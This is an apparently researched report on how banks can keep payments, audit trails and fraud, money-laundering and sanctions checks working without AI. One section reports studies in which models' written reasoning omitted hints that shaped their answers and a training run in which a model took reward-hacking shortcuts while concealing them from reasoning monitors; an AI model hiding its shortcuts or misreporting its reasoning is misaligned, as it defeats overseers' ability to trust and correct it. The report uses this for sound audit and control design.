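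All this makes it less likely that an AI could blind a well-defended bank today, but the scenario is still plausible, and a plan made now has to last for some years. The centre expects models with freely downloadable weights to reach similar ability during 2027, and an attacker who runs a model privately can remove its safeguards. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that the attack on the benefits department appeared to be AI-enabled, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that investigators haven't finished.

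To turn this into a scenario, a bank can follow the toolkit's advice to assume that several levels of control fail together at the worst time of day. T2's busiest day of 2025 was 30 June, with 679,624 payments, so the attack might begin at two in the afternoon on the last day of June. The bank cuts its outside connections to contain the attack, which leaves the fraud team without its scores and the engineers without their AI assistant. In two of the toolkit's examples, major banks can't send payments for four hours in the afternoon, and nobody has prepared paper procedures for the time-critical payments.

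### How many people it takes

The basic formula for manual capacity is short:

people needed = payments × staff-minutes per payment ÷ minutes each person works in the time available

T2 settled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day in 2025. If each payment took three minutes by hand, an average day would require about 2,900 people working 7.5 hours each, and 30 June, a busier day, would have required about 4,500. Three minutes is optimistic for a payment that might be worth millions.

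Now suppose that only 2,000 payments are critical, under 0.5% of the daily total. Each gets ten staff-minutes, enough for one person to enter it, a second to check and release it, and somebody to log it for reconciliation. Finishing those 20,000 staff-minutes of work in a six-hour window of 360 minutes takes about 56 people.

That number is manageable, but it is enough only if all 56 work without pause and the payments arrive evenly. If staff spend a fifth of their time on breaks and queries, the desk needs 70. If a fifth of the people on the list are ill, on holiday or not answering the phone, the list needs 87 names.

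A late start increases the number of people needed even more. Suppose the main system, which closes at 18:00, fails at 14:00, and managers wait the full two hours to see whether the engineers can restart it. The same 2,000 payments must then be processed in two hours, which takes 167 people before any allowance for breaks. It's better to call the staff in straight away and send them home if the system recovers.

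Fifty-six people are enough only if they also work at one shared desk. If the 2,000 payments came from 200 banks and each handled its own ten, each bank would have less than two hours of work in total. But each would still need one person to enter payments and another to check them, which makes 400 people altogether. Small banks therefore have good reason to share an emergency desk, provided they agree beforehand who may release whose money.

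### The objection that nobody could do it by hand

People could not run the full service of a modern payment system manually. TIPS, the euro area's instant payment platform, handled over 2.7 million euro payments a day in 2025. Processing them by hand at three minutes each would take about 18,000 people, and every payment would miss the ten-second limit. Galletti and Goldman doubt that banks have the staff and skills to run even the manual steps already in their continuity plans at scale, since AI now often filters and ranks the work before people see it.

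With the AI off, deterministic software can still process most payments, and people handle the ones it can't decide. T2, for example, settles payments in the order they arrive if the sender has enough money, and otherwise queues them by priority. These fixed rules require neither a clerk nor a model. If banks' fixed rules stopped 1% of an average day's T2 payments, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 96 people. Every further 1% would take another 96, so the number of reviewers depends heavily on how well each bank designs its rules and alert queues.

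The small manual service is for the rarer case in which the ordinary software has failed too, so a bank needs both.

A more serious worry is that tired people make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of 2,000 payments, they make 20 errors, and a second person who catches 90% of them still misses two. Two errors on large payments could be very expensive. CPMI-IOSCO suggests rebuilding failed computers from stored configuration files, partly because setting them up by hand also invites errors. It still lists semi-manual processing as an option for critical payments in a severe outage. Restoring the deterministic software quickly is the best way to keep the manual period short.

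### What spare staff cost

A permanent team of 87 people at €80,000 each would cost about €7 million a year and spend most of its time waiting. Giving five days of training a year to 87 people who already have other jobs would cost €174,000 a year, at €400 per person per day. If having either team ready would save €20 million in a serious outage, the permanent team pays for itself only if such an outage happens at least every three years or so, while the part-time team does so even if it happens once a century. These figures are assumptions, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if they were quite far off. T2 had two incidents with major impact in 2025.

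Planners can easily overlook that members of the part-time team leave their normal work when the alarm goes off, and that another fallback may need the same people.

The cost of an outage is harder to estimate than the cost of staff, and easy to exaggerate. T2 moves about €1.9 trillion a day. At an assumed interest rate of 2%, delaying all of it by a day would shift about €107 million in interest, but this is mostly a transfer, since the payers gain roughly what the payees lose. The real losses come from defaults, collapsed house sales, overtime and customers who stop trusting the bank.

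The bank pays for the spare staff, but its customers and other banks bear much of the damage from an outage. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore train too few people. This gives supervisors good reason to ask for the calculation behind a bank's staffing plan as well as the plan itself.

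## Keeping the ledger and the software open to human audit

An emergency desk with 87 trained people can't do much if nobody knows the right balances when it opens. The bank's records have to show what it has already paid, and why, without anyone asking an AI system. Auditors need the same records months later, as do customers who think the bank has made a mistake.

### What an auditor has to be able to do

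An auditor should be able to start from the Lyon tenant's instruction to send €900 of rent to Munich and follow one payment number through the name check, the fraud check, the message to TIPS and the entry in her account. It should be just as easy to work back from the entry to the instruction. Auditors work forwards to find payments that a customer ordered but the bank never posted, and backwards to find money that left an account without an order.

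Nobody can trace a million payments by hand, but an auditor can learn a lot from a random sample. If 1% of payments had a broken trail, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such payment about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. At 15 minutes per payment, one auditor could trace the sample in about ten working days.

The auditor also has to reproduce the decisions made along the way, by applying the rule in force at the time to the facts the bank had then and arriving at the same result.

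Then the auditor reconciles the totals. Suppose the bank started the day with €50 million in TIPS, and its own list shows €12.4 million received, €13.1 million sent and no other movements. It should have €49.3 million left. If TIPS shows €49,299,100, the auditor looks for a €900 payment that TIPS sent and the bank didn't record. The auditor still has to trace individual payments, because the totals can match even when two equal and opposite errors cancel out or a payment went to the wrong landlord.

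The Financial Stability Board notes that operators of market infrastructure are exploring AI for settlement and reconciliation. A model can save clerks time by suggesting which entries belong together. But if the same model both corrects payments and reconciles them, it may make the same mistake twice and report that the records match. Deterministic software should compare the records, and a person should explain any entries that don't match.

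### A ledger that AI cannot write to

Only one program should be able to write to the ledger, and that program should be deterministic. AI systems get a login that lets them read records and propose changes. If the repair tool suggests a new account number for a stuck payment, the suggestion goes into a queue, and the posting program acts on it only after a clerk approves it and it passes the fixed checks. The database's access rights have to enforce these limits, because hidden instructions could override an instruction telling the model not to touch the ledger.

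The posting program records every payment as two equal entries, a method called double entry. When the rent leaves Lyon, the French bank owes the tenant €900 less and holds €900 less in TIPS. The program rejects any posting whose two sides differ. Staff who find a mistake add a reversing entry and leave the original in place, so the books show both the error and the correction.

Alongside the ledger, the bank needs a log where programs can add lines but can't change or delete them. It should be plain text, with dates and amounts written out, so that an auditor can open it on any computer or print it. To expose tampering, each line can end with a fingerprint, a short code that a standard formula computes from that line and the fingerprint before it. Changing a digit in one line makes that line's fingerprint and every later one wrong. An administrator could recompute them all, so the bank should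 send the last fingerprint of each day to someone outside its control, such as its external auditor.

For every decision that involves a model, the log has to include what went into the model and what came out. An invented bank might keep this record of an ordinary, non-instant transfer:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Payment | No. 20931, €18,000 to a builder, ordered at 09:14 |
| Facts given to the model | First payment to this payee; customer's largest this year; usual phone |
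| Model | Fraud model, version 4.2 |
| Output | Score of 0.83 |
| Rule in force | Hold any payment scoring 0.80 or more |
| Result | Held at 09:14 |
| Exception | Released at 09:31 by M. Laurent, who phoned the customer and checked the builder's invoice |
| Ledger entry | No. 55810 |

An auditor without AI can confirm that the fraud score of 0.83 is above the threshold of 0.80, that the hold followed from the rule, and that a person had a reason for lifting it. But recomputing the score requires the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. A bank that wants anyone to be able to check the score by hand can use a simpler model that adds up points, say 40 for a new payee and 25 for an unusually large amount. This model will probably miss some fraud that a more complicated one would catch.

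The log should name the one person who approved each exception. If someone else entered the payment, the log should record that too. An entry such as "approved by the payments team" gives an auditor nobody to question, and shared logins cause the same problem. Paper records kept during manual operation need the same names and numbers.

Storing all this is cheap. At two kilobytes per payment, a million payments a month take up 24 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Getting enough information about a supplier's model is harder. The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) calls for contracts with outside suppliers to include audit rights and enough technical documentation for the bank to validate the model itself. It also calls for a log of versions, changes and approvals, and would have banks keep retired models on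 a list for at least ten years. The draft's definition of a model covers decision rules and even some spreadsheets, so a bank couldn't avoid these duties just by replacing its AI with an undocumented spreadsheet.

### Horizon

Software without AI can be just as closed to inspection. Starting in 1999, the British Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, generally had to repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases.

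Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In October 2015, a sub-postmistress from Dalmellington in Scotland moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the arrival of the £8,000 four times. The books now showed £24,000 more than the branch had received. Comparing the £8,000 sent with the £32,000 recorded as received would have exposed the error.

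Sub-postmasters could print their own branch's transactions but had no direct access to Fujitsu's fuller records or its list of known errors, so it was very hard for them to tell a software fault from a typing mistake or theft by an assistant. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. A branch had to declare its accounts before it could go on trading, and a sub-postmaster who disagreed with the figures had to ring a helpline. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

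Remote access made the branch accounts even less reliable as evidence. In a 2019 High Court judgment, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete data in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if the sub-postmaster had made it. The Post Office had publicly denied that such access existed. Until July 2015, the logs for Fujitsu's most powerful users recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did in between, so nobody could tell who had changed what.

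The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that Post Office employees, some senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened to them.

Better logs would have helped, because an auditor could have traced ledger entries back to their source and found those that no customer or sub-postmaster had made. But Fujitsu already had records that the Post Office often didn't ask for, so a bank shouldn't assume that someone will read a log just because it's good. The people who bear the loss need a right to see their own account records, and a way to mark an amount as disputed so that it doesn't become a debt during an investigation. If an AI system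 keeps blocking a customer's payments and the bank will only say that the computer flagged them, the customer is in a similar position to a sub-postmaster.

### Perrow and the T2 slowdown

The operators of T2 had far better access to their system than any sub-postmaster had to Horizon, but on 24 November 2025 they still needed four hours to stop a fault in it. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, may help explain why. Perrow argued that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The first is complexity, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. In such a system, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands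 them. Safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

*Operational matters* (Körner, 2026), a presentation by the European Central Bank, traces the T2 fault to a component that logged queries from banks' computers. A software release had changed the format of the log to make it easier to read. The new formatting used an abnormal amount of processing capacity and left too little for other work. From 16:00, T2 slowed severely, and so did the screens through which bank staff use it. Settlement between banks closed at 19:30 instead of 18:00. The operators stopped the process responsible at 20:05, and the next business day didn't begin until 23:04. An emergency fix removed the new logging the following evening.

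Much of this fits Perrow's argument. Someone reviewing a change to a log's layout would have had little reason to think about settlement, but logging and settlement shared processors. The steps that close the business day run in a fixed order, so a delay to one held up the rest. The change was also uncomfortably close to what an auditor would ask for, since it was meant to help people read the system's records.

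Other parts fit less well. Perrow reserved the term "system accident" for several failures that interact, whereas this was one faulty change. A test with a realistic number of queries might have caught the fault, so it's hard to call the failure inevitable. The damage was also limited because T2 had some slack in the evening. Körner reports delays and undelivered directory files but no lost payments. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, have long replied to Perrow that training and a culture of reporting mistakes can make complex, tightly coupled systems very safe. The T2 case doesn't settle that argument, but it does suggest that software changes deserve suspicion even when they look harmless. Two outages in the summer of 2026 suggest the same, and The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026)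 traces both to a single update.

The case is a reason to keep the audit trail separate from engineers' diagnostic logs. The audit record is a few lines per payment, and the posting program should write it in the same step as the ledger entry. If the program can't write the record, it shouldn't post the payment. Diagnostic logs are much larger and mostly useful for finding faults. Diagnostic logging should have its own limited share of computing power, and an operator should be able to switch it off without stopping a payment or losing any part of the audit trail.

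### Why a model's explanation isn't an audit record

Auditors still need the inputs, versions and rules for every decision, even when a large language model can generate an explanation on request. Both that explanation and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer are generated text, which may leave out what actually determined the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Both models are old, but there is little sign that newer ones have solved the problem. Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that recent models can increasingly solve hard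 tasks without writing out their intermediate steps in detail.

Training can make the written reasoning even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. The researchers looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of these shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with them became 61% rarer in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

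A bank that fine-tuned a model until its explanations satisfied the compliance department could similarly end up with explanations that read better but reveal less. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't involve payments, but it's a good reason not to train a model on auditors' approval of its explanations.

The reasoning can still be useful to investigators. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, notes that Google calls reading it one of its most effective ways of monitoring models, and avoids training directly against its monitors so that the text stays informative. Exame describes tests in which the reasoning helped a monitoring model spot problems, but also a British test in which it made the monitor miss more violations. A bank can store the explanation as one more output of the model. If it includes a claim that a payee's address looked false, someone can check the address, and the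 result belongs in the audit record.

The bank may have to trust the supplier about which model the log should name, since the supplier could send a request to a cheaper model without telling the bank. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the extra computing at about 72 times the normal amount, and checking one proof takes about 17 seconds. That is far too slow for instant payments, though perhaps not for occasional spot checks. A valid proof would show which model replied but not whether the reply was right.

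### Code that nobody has read

Keeping AI out of the ledger achieves little if an AI wrote the posting program and no one at the bank understands it. Human code review only partly solves this, because a reviewer who receives 5,000 new lines a day will skim them.

Formal verification lets people check code without reading all of it. People first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. An AI then writes the program and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and a separate program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have such a proof than a human review of AI-generated code. He argues that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects an invalid proof. The checker is small and deterministic, so an auditor can run it on a computer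 with no AI and no internet connection.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that formal software verification can work on a large scale. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing tests into specifications, and a checker called Rocq verified the proofs. One of the bugs found was in an image decoder and required an input of about 64 megabytes to trigger, which helps explain why years of ordinary testing had missed it.

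EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that a program started at any of these entry points will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs hold only for programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled computing environment. A bank would need to prove more, because a program can pay the same bill twice without crashing.

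A specification for the posting program might begin like this:

1. In every posting, the debits equal the credits.
2. No payment number appears in more than one posting.
3. No posting takes an account below its agreed limit.
4. The program never changes or deletes an existing entry.

Suppose the bank left out the second rule. A program could then post the tenant's €900 twice, with both postings balanced, and the checker would accept the proof because the program met the specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. If the rules are in plain language, a payments clerk who has never programmed could notice that the second rule is missing. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal version means the same as the plain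 one, and the bank should be able to name that person.

Written rules help with finding bugs even when nobody attempts a full proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude Mythos 5 searched real programs for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should have followed. When it reviewed the code without being told the rules, it found 11, and with the rules it found 20. Using a method based on informal proofs, it found 8 without the rules and all 21 with them. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, but they would presumably benefit too.

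The checker can also have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a fault in Lean, another widely used checker, that briefly let it accept a false proof in the summer of 2026. Programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A bank can run two checkers so that one can catch errors the other misses, just as it keeps two records of its payments.

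A valid proof doesn't mean that anyone understands the code. When Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, their proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Asked whether he understood it, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich answered "Not yet" (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Mathematicians can take years to catch up, but a bank may have only an afternoon to understand a broken payment system. Proofs about what a program computes also don't normally cover how much processing power it uses, so a proof that T2's logging component wrote correct logs wouldn't have prevented the November slowdown.

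A bank without AI would also struggle to update a verified program. It could keep running the program and rechecking the old proof indefinitely, but a new law or message format would require a change to the program, and people could hardly rewrite the proof by hand. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs for the 123 libraries total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. The bank would have to run the changed program without a proof and depend on its engineers to read and test it, which is feasible only if the posting program is small. At 200 lines an hour, an engineer can read 3,000 lines in two working days, but 300,000 lines would take most of a year.

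## Replacing AI in fraud, money-laundering and sanctions checks

A small, well-tested posting program can refuse to pay the same bill twice, but it can't detect that a customer is paying a scammer. Banks run separate checks for fraud, money laundering and sanctions, and AI now helps with all three. Each check needs its own substitute for AI, mainly because the deadlines differ. A fraud check has to finish in seconds, while banks compare customers with sanctions lists daily and look for money laundering over weeks.

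### Three checks and their deadlines

A fraud check estimates whether a payment is a theft, either by someone who has taken over the account or by someone who has talked the customer into paying. It has to finish before the money leaves, because thieves usually move it on immediately. For a euro instant payment, the check must take less than ten seconds.

Much of the legal pressure comes from refund rules, which are about to get stricter in the EU. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to vote on a new Payment Services Regulation on 14 December 2026. The regulation would require banks to fully refund customers deceived by a fraudster impersonating the bank, provided they promptly told the bank and the police. Victims of romance and investment scams would not get this right. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final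 compromise texts published* reports that the regulation also requires real-time monitoring of instant transfers and links refunds to failures to monitor. Neither summary mentions a duty to use AI, so fixed rules could presumably count as monitoring.

Banks check for money laundering by looking for patterns, such as an account that receives forty small payments and sends the total abroad the same evening. They report what they find to the authorities afterwards. A US bank generally has 30 days after detecting suspicious activity to file its report. Most of this work can wait a few days, although a bank that already suspects a particular payment may have to hold it.

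Sanctions checks are the strictest duty but need the simplest calculation, which is comparing names with a list. The European Union's instant payments law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), requires a daily check, and the maximum fine for neglecting it must be at least 10% of a firm's annual turnover, or €5 million for an individual. The law also took the asset-freeze check out of instant transfers, so an AI outage can't interrupt that check in the middle of a payment. Checks against other lists, such as American ones, can still take place during the payment.

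### Failing open and failing closed

When a check doesn't answer, payment software has to either fail open and let the payment through or fail closed and stop it.

A fault at PayPal in August 2025 let unchecked payments through and, within days, led banks to block legitimate ones. PayPal normally filters out fraudulent direct debits, which are requests to pull money from a customer's bank account. The Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that the filter had largely or completely failed and that PayPal had sent unvetted debits to banks, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. German banks noticed millions of suspicious debits and, with no quick way to separate good debits from bad, blocked PayPal's payments. The newspaper put the total at over €10 billion, while a banking source told Reuters it was between hundreds of millions and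 billions. Honest merchants had to wait for their money, as TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* describes. The reports don't say whether the filter used AI, but an AI filter that failed in the same way would have led to the same result.

For fraud, a single default for every payment is a poor choice. A bank can do better by comparing the two possible mistakes and holding a payment if

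chance of fraud × amount > chance it is honest × cost of stopping an honest payment

About one in 10,000 transactions at the British bank Monzo is fraudulent, according to its *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*. If stopping an honest payment costs €5 in phone calls and annoyance, holding a payment with this average risk makes sense only above about €50,000. If first payments to a new payee are 50 times as likely to be fraudulent, the threshold for them falls to about €1,000. When the fraud check is unavailable, the software could therefore let the monthly rent through but block a first payment of €4,000 to a stranger. For both decisions, it needs only the amount and the list of people the customer has paid before.

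Money-laundering checks should usually fail open, letting payments through when the model is down, because stopping every payment would do far more harm than filing a report late, when reports aren't due for weeks. The bank stores records of the payments and examines them when the model is working again, or runs fixed rules over them overnight if it stays down. Some criminals will have emptied their accounts by then. To limit this, the bank can keep a plain list of accounts already under investigation and continue to hold payments from them.

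When a sanctions check can't run, the bank should block only the people that check concerns. If the daily check fails, the bank still has yesterday's results for existing customers, so it only has to deal with new customers and new names on the list. It can stop opening accounts for a few hours while clerks search the customer database for the new names. If the EU adds 50 names, eight clerks taking five minutes a name will finish in about half an hour. Ordinary software can do this faster and can allow for spelling variants such as Aleksandr and Alexander. It will produce more false alarms than a good model, but clerks can clear those by comparing dates of birth. They can clear ordinary transfers abroad in the same way while the payments wait, but the software has to reject an instant payment that matches another country's list because that payment can't wait.

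### Keeping the fixed rules ready

A bank that loses its fraud model should switch first to a set of fixed rules that it has kept up to date. For example, a rule might stop any first payment above €500 from a phone that the customer registered in the past day. Writing such rules during an emergency is risky, as Tesco Bank found in November 2016.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) describes how criminals generated valid debit card numbers and began with 579 transactions in the early hours of a Saturday. Staff emailed an inbox that nobody read at weekends, and 21 hours passed before anyone reached the fraud specialists. The specialists wrote a rule to block the payments, most of which came from Brazil, and agreed to meet at seven the next morning, but nobody monitored the rule in the meantime. It didn't work because it used the euro's currency code instead of Brazil's country code, and the team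 took almost four more hours to find the mistake. Even the corrected rule missed some payments, because the bank had set up its systems so that transactions on replaced cards never reached the fraud software.

Tesco Bank eventually blocked all online and contactless debit card payments for over 13 hours, while leaving chip-and-PIN purchases and cash machines available. The criminals took £2.26 million, and the FCA fined the bank £16.4 million. A year earlier, after a warning from Visa, the bank had blocked the same kind of payment on its credit cards but not on its debit cards. The case shows how an untested rule can fail. AI wasn't the cause, but a bank that hurriedly replaces a model with rules could make the same mistakes.

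Running the rules beside the model every day is a good way to avoid this. The rules evaluate every payment but don't act on it, and analysts later compare both sets of results with the confirmed frauds. Suppose a month's 1,000 frauds divide like this:

| | Rules flagged it | Rules missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged it | 450 | 350 |
| Model missed it | 50 | 150 |

The model found 80% of the fraud and the rules found 50%. The analysts study the 350 frauds that only the model found. If 120 of them happened within an hour after a change of phone number, someone can write a rule for that and run it over last month's payments to count the false alarms. Analysts should also remove rules that no longer find any fraud.

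The output of each of Monzo's fraud controls depends only on its inputs, so engineers can test a new control on old payments before using it. Monzo also keeps the models that detect fraud separate from the controls that decide what to do about it. A bank with this design could replace a model with fixed rules without changing the rest of the system, provided the rules can still get their data. If the model and the rules both get data on whether a payee is new from the same service, losing that service disables both. Monzo's service returns only the facts it loads in time, so each fallback rule needs to specify what to do when a fact is missing.

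Running the rules in parallel with the model probably makes the rules look more effective than they are, because criminals give up on tricks that the model reliably stops. Those tricks disappear from the data but may return once the model is gone. Letting the rules alone decide a random 1% of payments on one day each month would give a slightly better measure, with a modest increase in fraud, but criminals would hardly notice such a short gap and so would be unlikely to bring the old tricks back.

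The law limits what the rules may do. In the EU, the name check must not stop a payer from authorising the payment. Under the planned regulation, the payee's bank could return suspect money if it had "objectively justified reasons", but a name mismatch alone wouldn't be enough, according to the software vendor Finologee. Each rule therefore needs a written reason that a bank employee can give to a customer.

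### Shrinking the alert queue

Fixed rules usually stop more honest payments than a model does, which leaves staff with more alerts to review. Suppose a large bank handles five million payments a day. Its model flags 0.1% of them, or 5,000, and its old rules flag 0.5%, or 25,000. If each alert takes six minutes and each reviewer works 7.5 hours a day, the bank needs about 67 reviewers with the model and 333 without it. Reviewers can't clear an instant payment within the ten seconds allowed, so the software refuses the flagged payment and a reviewer then decides whether the customer may send it again.

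At Monzo's rate of fraud, the bank would face 500 fraudulent payments a day. If the model flags 80% of them and the rules flag 50%, 92% of the model's alerts and 99% of the rules' alerts are false alarms. For comparison, Flagright, which sells monitoring software, cites a McKinsey estimate that common transaction-monitoring systems produce up to 90% false positives.

The 500 frauds in this example are worth €300,000. Payments under €100 account for €10,000 of that, payments from €100 to €1,000 for €90,000, and payments over €1,000 for €200,000. All the frauds over €1,000 go to new payees. The rules flag half the fraud in each group, and the example makes the optimistic assumption that reviewers recognise every fraud they see.

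The bank has 67 reviewers and 25,000 alerts, so it needs to remove 20,000 alerts. It starts with a value threshold. About 12,000 alerts concern payments under €100. Reviewing them would take 1,200 hours and save €5,000, or roughly €4 an hour, so the bank lets these payments through without review.

Next, the bank refuses all instant payments above €1,000 to new payees, which removes another 3,000 alerts. The instant payments law lets customers set their own maximum but doesn't give banks the right to lower everyone's maximum in an emergency, so the bank's lawyers have to settle in advance what its account terms allow.

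For the remaining 10,000 alerts, the bank uses a delay. A bank can't hold an instant payment overnight without the customer's agreement, but if the customer agrees to a later time, the ten-second limit starts then. The software offers to send the payment the next day and meanwhile asks the customer to read a description of common scams and confirm or cancel. The delay only postpones the reviewers' work unless the customer's answer settles the alert. Suppose customers settle half of these alerts, leaving 5,000 for the reviewers. Some victims will confirm because the fraudster is coaching them on the phone, so assume that 40% of the fraud in the customers' half still goes through.

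| Arrangement | Alerts for people | Reviewers | Fraud let through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5,000 | 67 | €60,000 |
| Old rules, every alert reviewed | 25,000 | 333 | €150,000 |
| Old rules with threshold, cap and delay | 5,000 | 67 | €64,000, later €124,000 |
| Cap alone | 0 | 0 | €100,000, later €200,000 |
| No check | 0 | 0 | €300,000 |

The later figures assume that criminals learn about the cap and send half of the blocked money in smaller payments, but the cap is still effective. On the first day, the cap, which is a single line of deterministic code, lets through less fraud than 333 reviewers working from the old rules.

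If the bank normally handles 15,000 payments a day above €1,000 to new payees, the cap stops 75 frauds and 14,925 honest payments, including deposits on flats and payments to builders. If one in ten of these honest customers rings for six minutes, the bank needs 20 more people on the phones. Tesco Bank's fraud line received 3,887 calls on the Sunday of its attack, against a forecast of 61, and 94.4% of the callers gave up waiting. Its software had kept sending automatic texts asking customers to ring. Monzo limits how many times each automatic action can run before it stops and alerts an engineer. Such a limit on Tesco Bank's texts would have prevented the overload on its phone line. But when a limit on blocking payments is reached, further payments go through even during a real attack, so somebody has to answer the alert.

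Fraud is too rare for random sampling to catch much of what the rules miss. It's better to list the accounts that received first-time payments from the most customers that day, because stolen money often ends up in a few accounts. An ordinary database query can produce the list, and one person can examine the top 40 in under a working day at ten minutes each.

Reviewers should check the remaining alerts in order of expected loss rather than order of arrival. Software can calculate the expected loss by multiplying the payment amount by the share of past alerts from the same rule that were fraud. If 2% of a rule's past alerts were fraud, a €1,500 payment it stops scores €30. If 10% were fraud, a €150 payment scores €15, so reviewers check the larger payment first.

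### What a bank loses without AI

The Financial Stability Board warns that firms that don't adopt AI may be less able to manage fraud, and Monzo's experience supports this. According to a summary by Best Practice AI, its fraud rate on prepaid cards fell from 0.85% in June 2016 to under 0.1% by January 2017, and its false alarms fell from over 60% to 25%. Monzo's *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning* (2017) credits rules and machine learning together, so the figures don't show how much the model contributed.

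The newest tools have added to the gains. Monzo's *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime* describes an agent that interrupts risky payments and asks the customer for an explanation and evidence, such as an invoice. A large language model extracts facts from the reply, and a conventional model uses them to estimate the chance of fraud, all in under ten seconds. Monzo says it now prevents over 20% more authorised fraud, in which the customer makes the payment, and sends fewer legitimate payments to human reviewers. Monzo compared the agent with its earlier models and staff, so the gain over fixed rules is probably larger. Without the agent, the questions would still be useful, but customers would again sometimes wait hours for a person to read their answers.

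Criminals may also attack during an outage. No bank appears to have published its fraud losses from the failure of an AI system. The nearest evidence is from the British bank TSB, which locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved to a new IT system in April 2018. Fraud attempts at one point reached 70 times the normal level, according to Computer Weekly's *Massive increase in fraud attacks on TSB customers during IT meltdown*. Writing as TSB's chairman in *Learning the lessons of the TSB fraud attack*, Meddings (2018) said that almost all UK bank fraud targeted its customers for a fortnight. *More than 1,300 TSB customers suffer fraud from IT meltdown* reports that thieves took money from over 1,300 of them. The Independent's *TSB IT meltdown cost bank £330m and 80,000 customers* puts TSB's "fraud and operational losses" at £49 million but doesn't give the fraud losses separately.

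The TSB attackers exploited customers' confusion during a widely known outage, partly by sending fake messages that claimed to be from the bank. A missing fraud model would be less visible, but criminals often send small test payments, as they did at Tesco Bank, and would probably discover the gap. An outage at a large AI supplier would be public within minutes and could affect many banks at once. If fraud attempts at the invented bank rose tenfold, losses would be €3 million a day with no check, compared with €640,000 with the rules, threshold, cap and delay. The lower figure assumes that criminals have not yet adapted to the cap.

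Giving up the model for good would be expensive too. The bank couldn't refuse 15,000 payments a day for years, so it would probably have to remove the cap and review every alert. By the figures above, this would let through about €33 million more fraud a year and require 266 more reviewers. It therefore makes sense to use the model on ordinary days. Two analysts to maintain the rules might cost €160,000 a year. Once criminals have adapted, the rules and the existing reviewers save €76,000 a day compared with the cap alone, so the analysts would cover their cost if the model were unavailable for a little over two days a year.

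## Settling between banks when the main system is down

After a payment passes its fraud check, the money still has to move between the banks. Large euro payments mostly move through T2. T2 and its predecessor, TARGET2, have stopped several times since 2020, twice for most of a working day. None of the published accounts attributes these failures, or a similar one at the Bank of England in 2014, to AI. The failures are still good evidence of how much people can settle by hand when ordinary computers fail, and of why standby computers often don't help.

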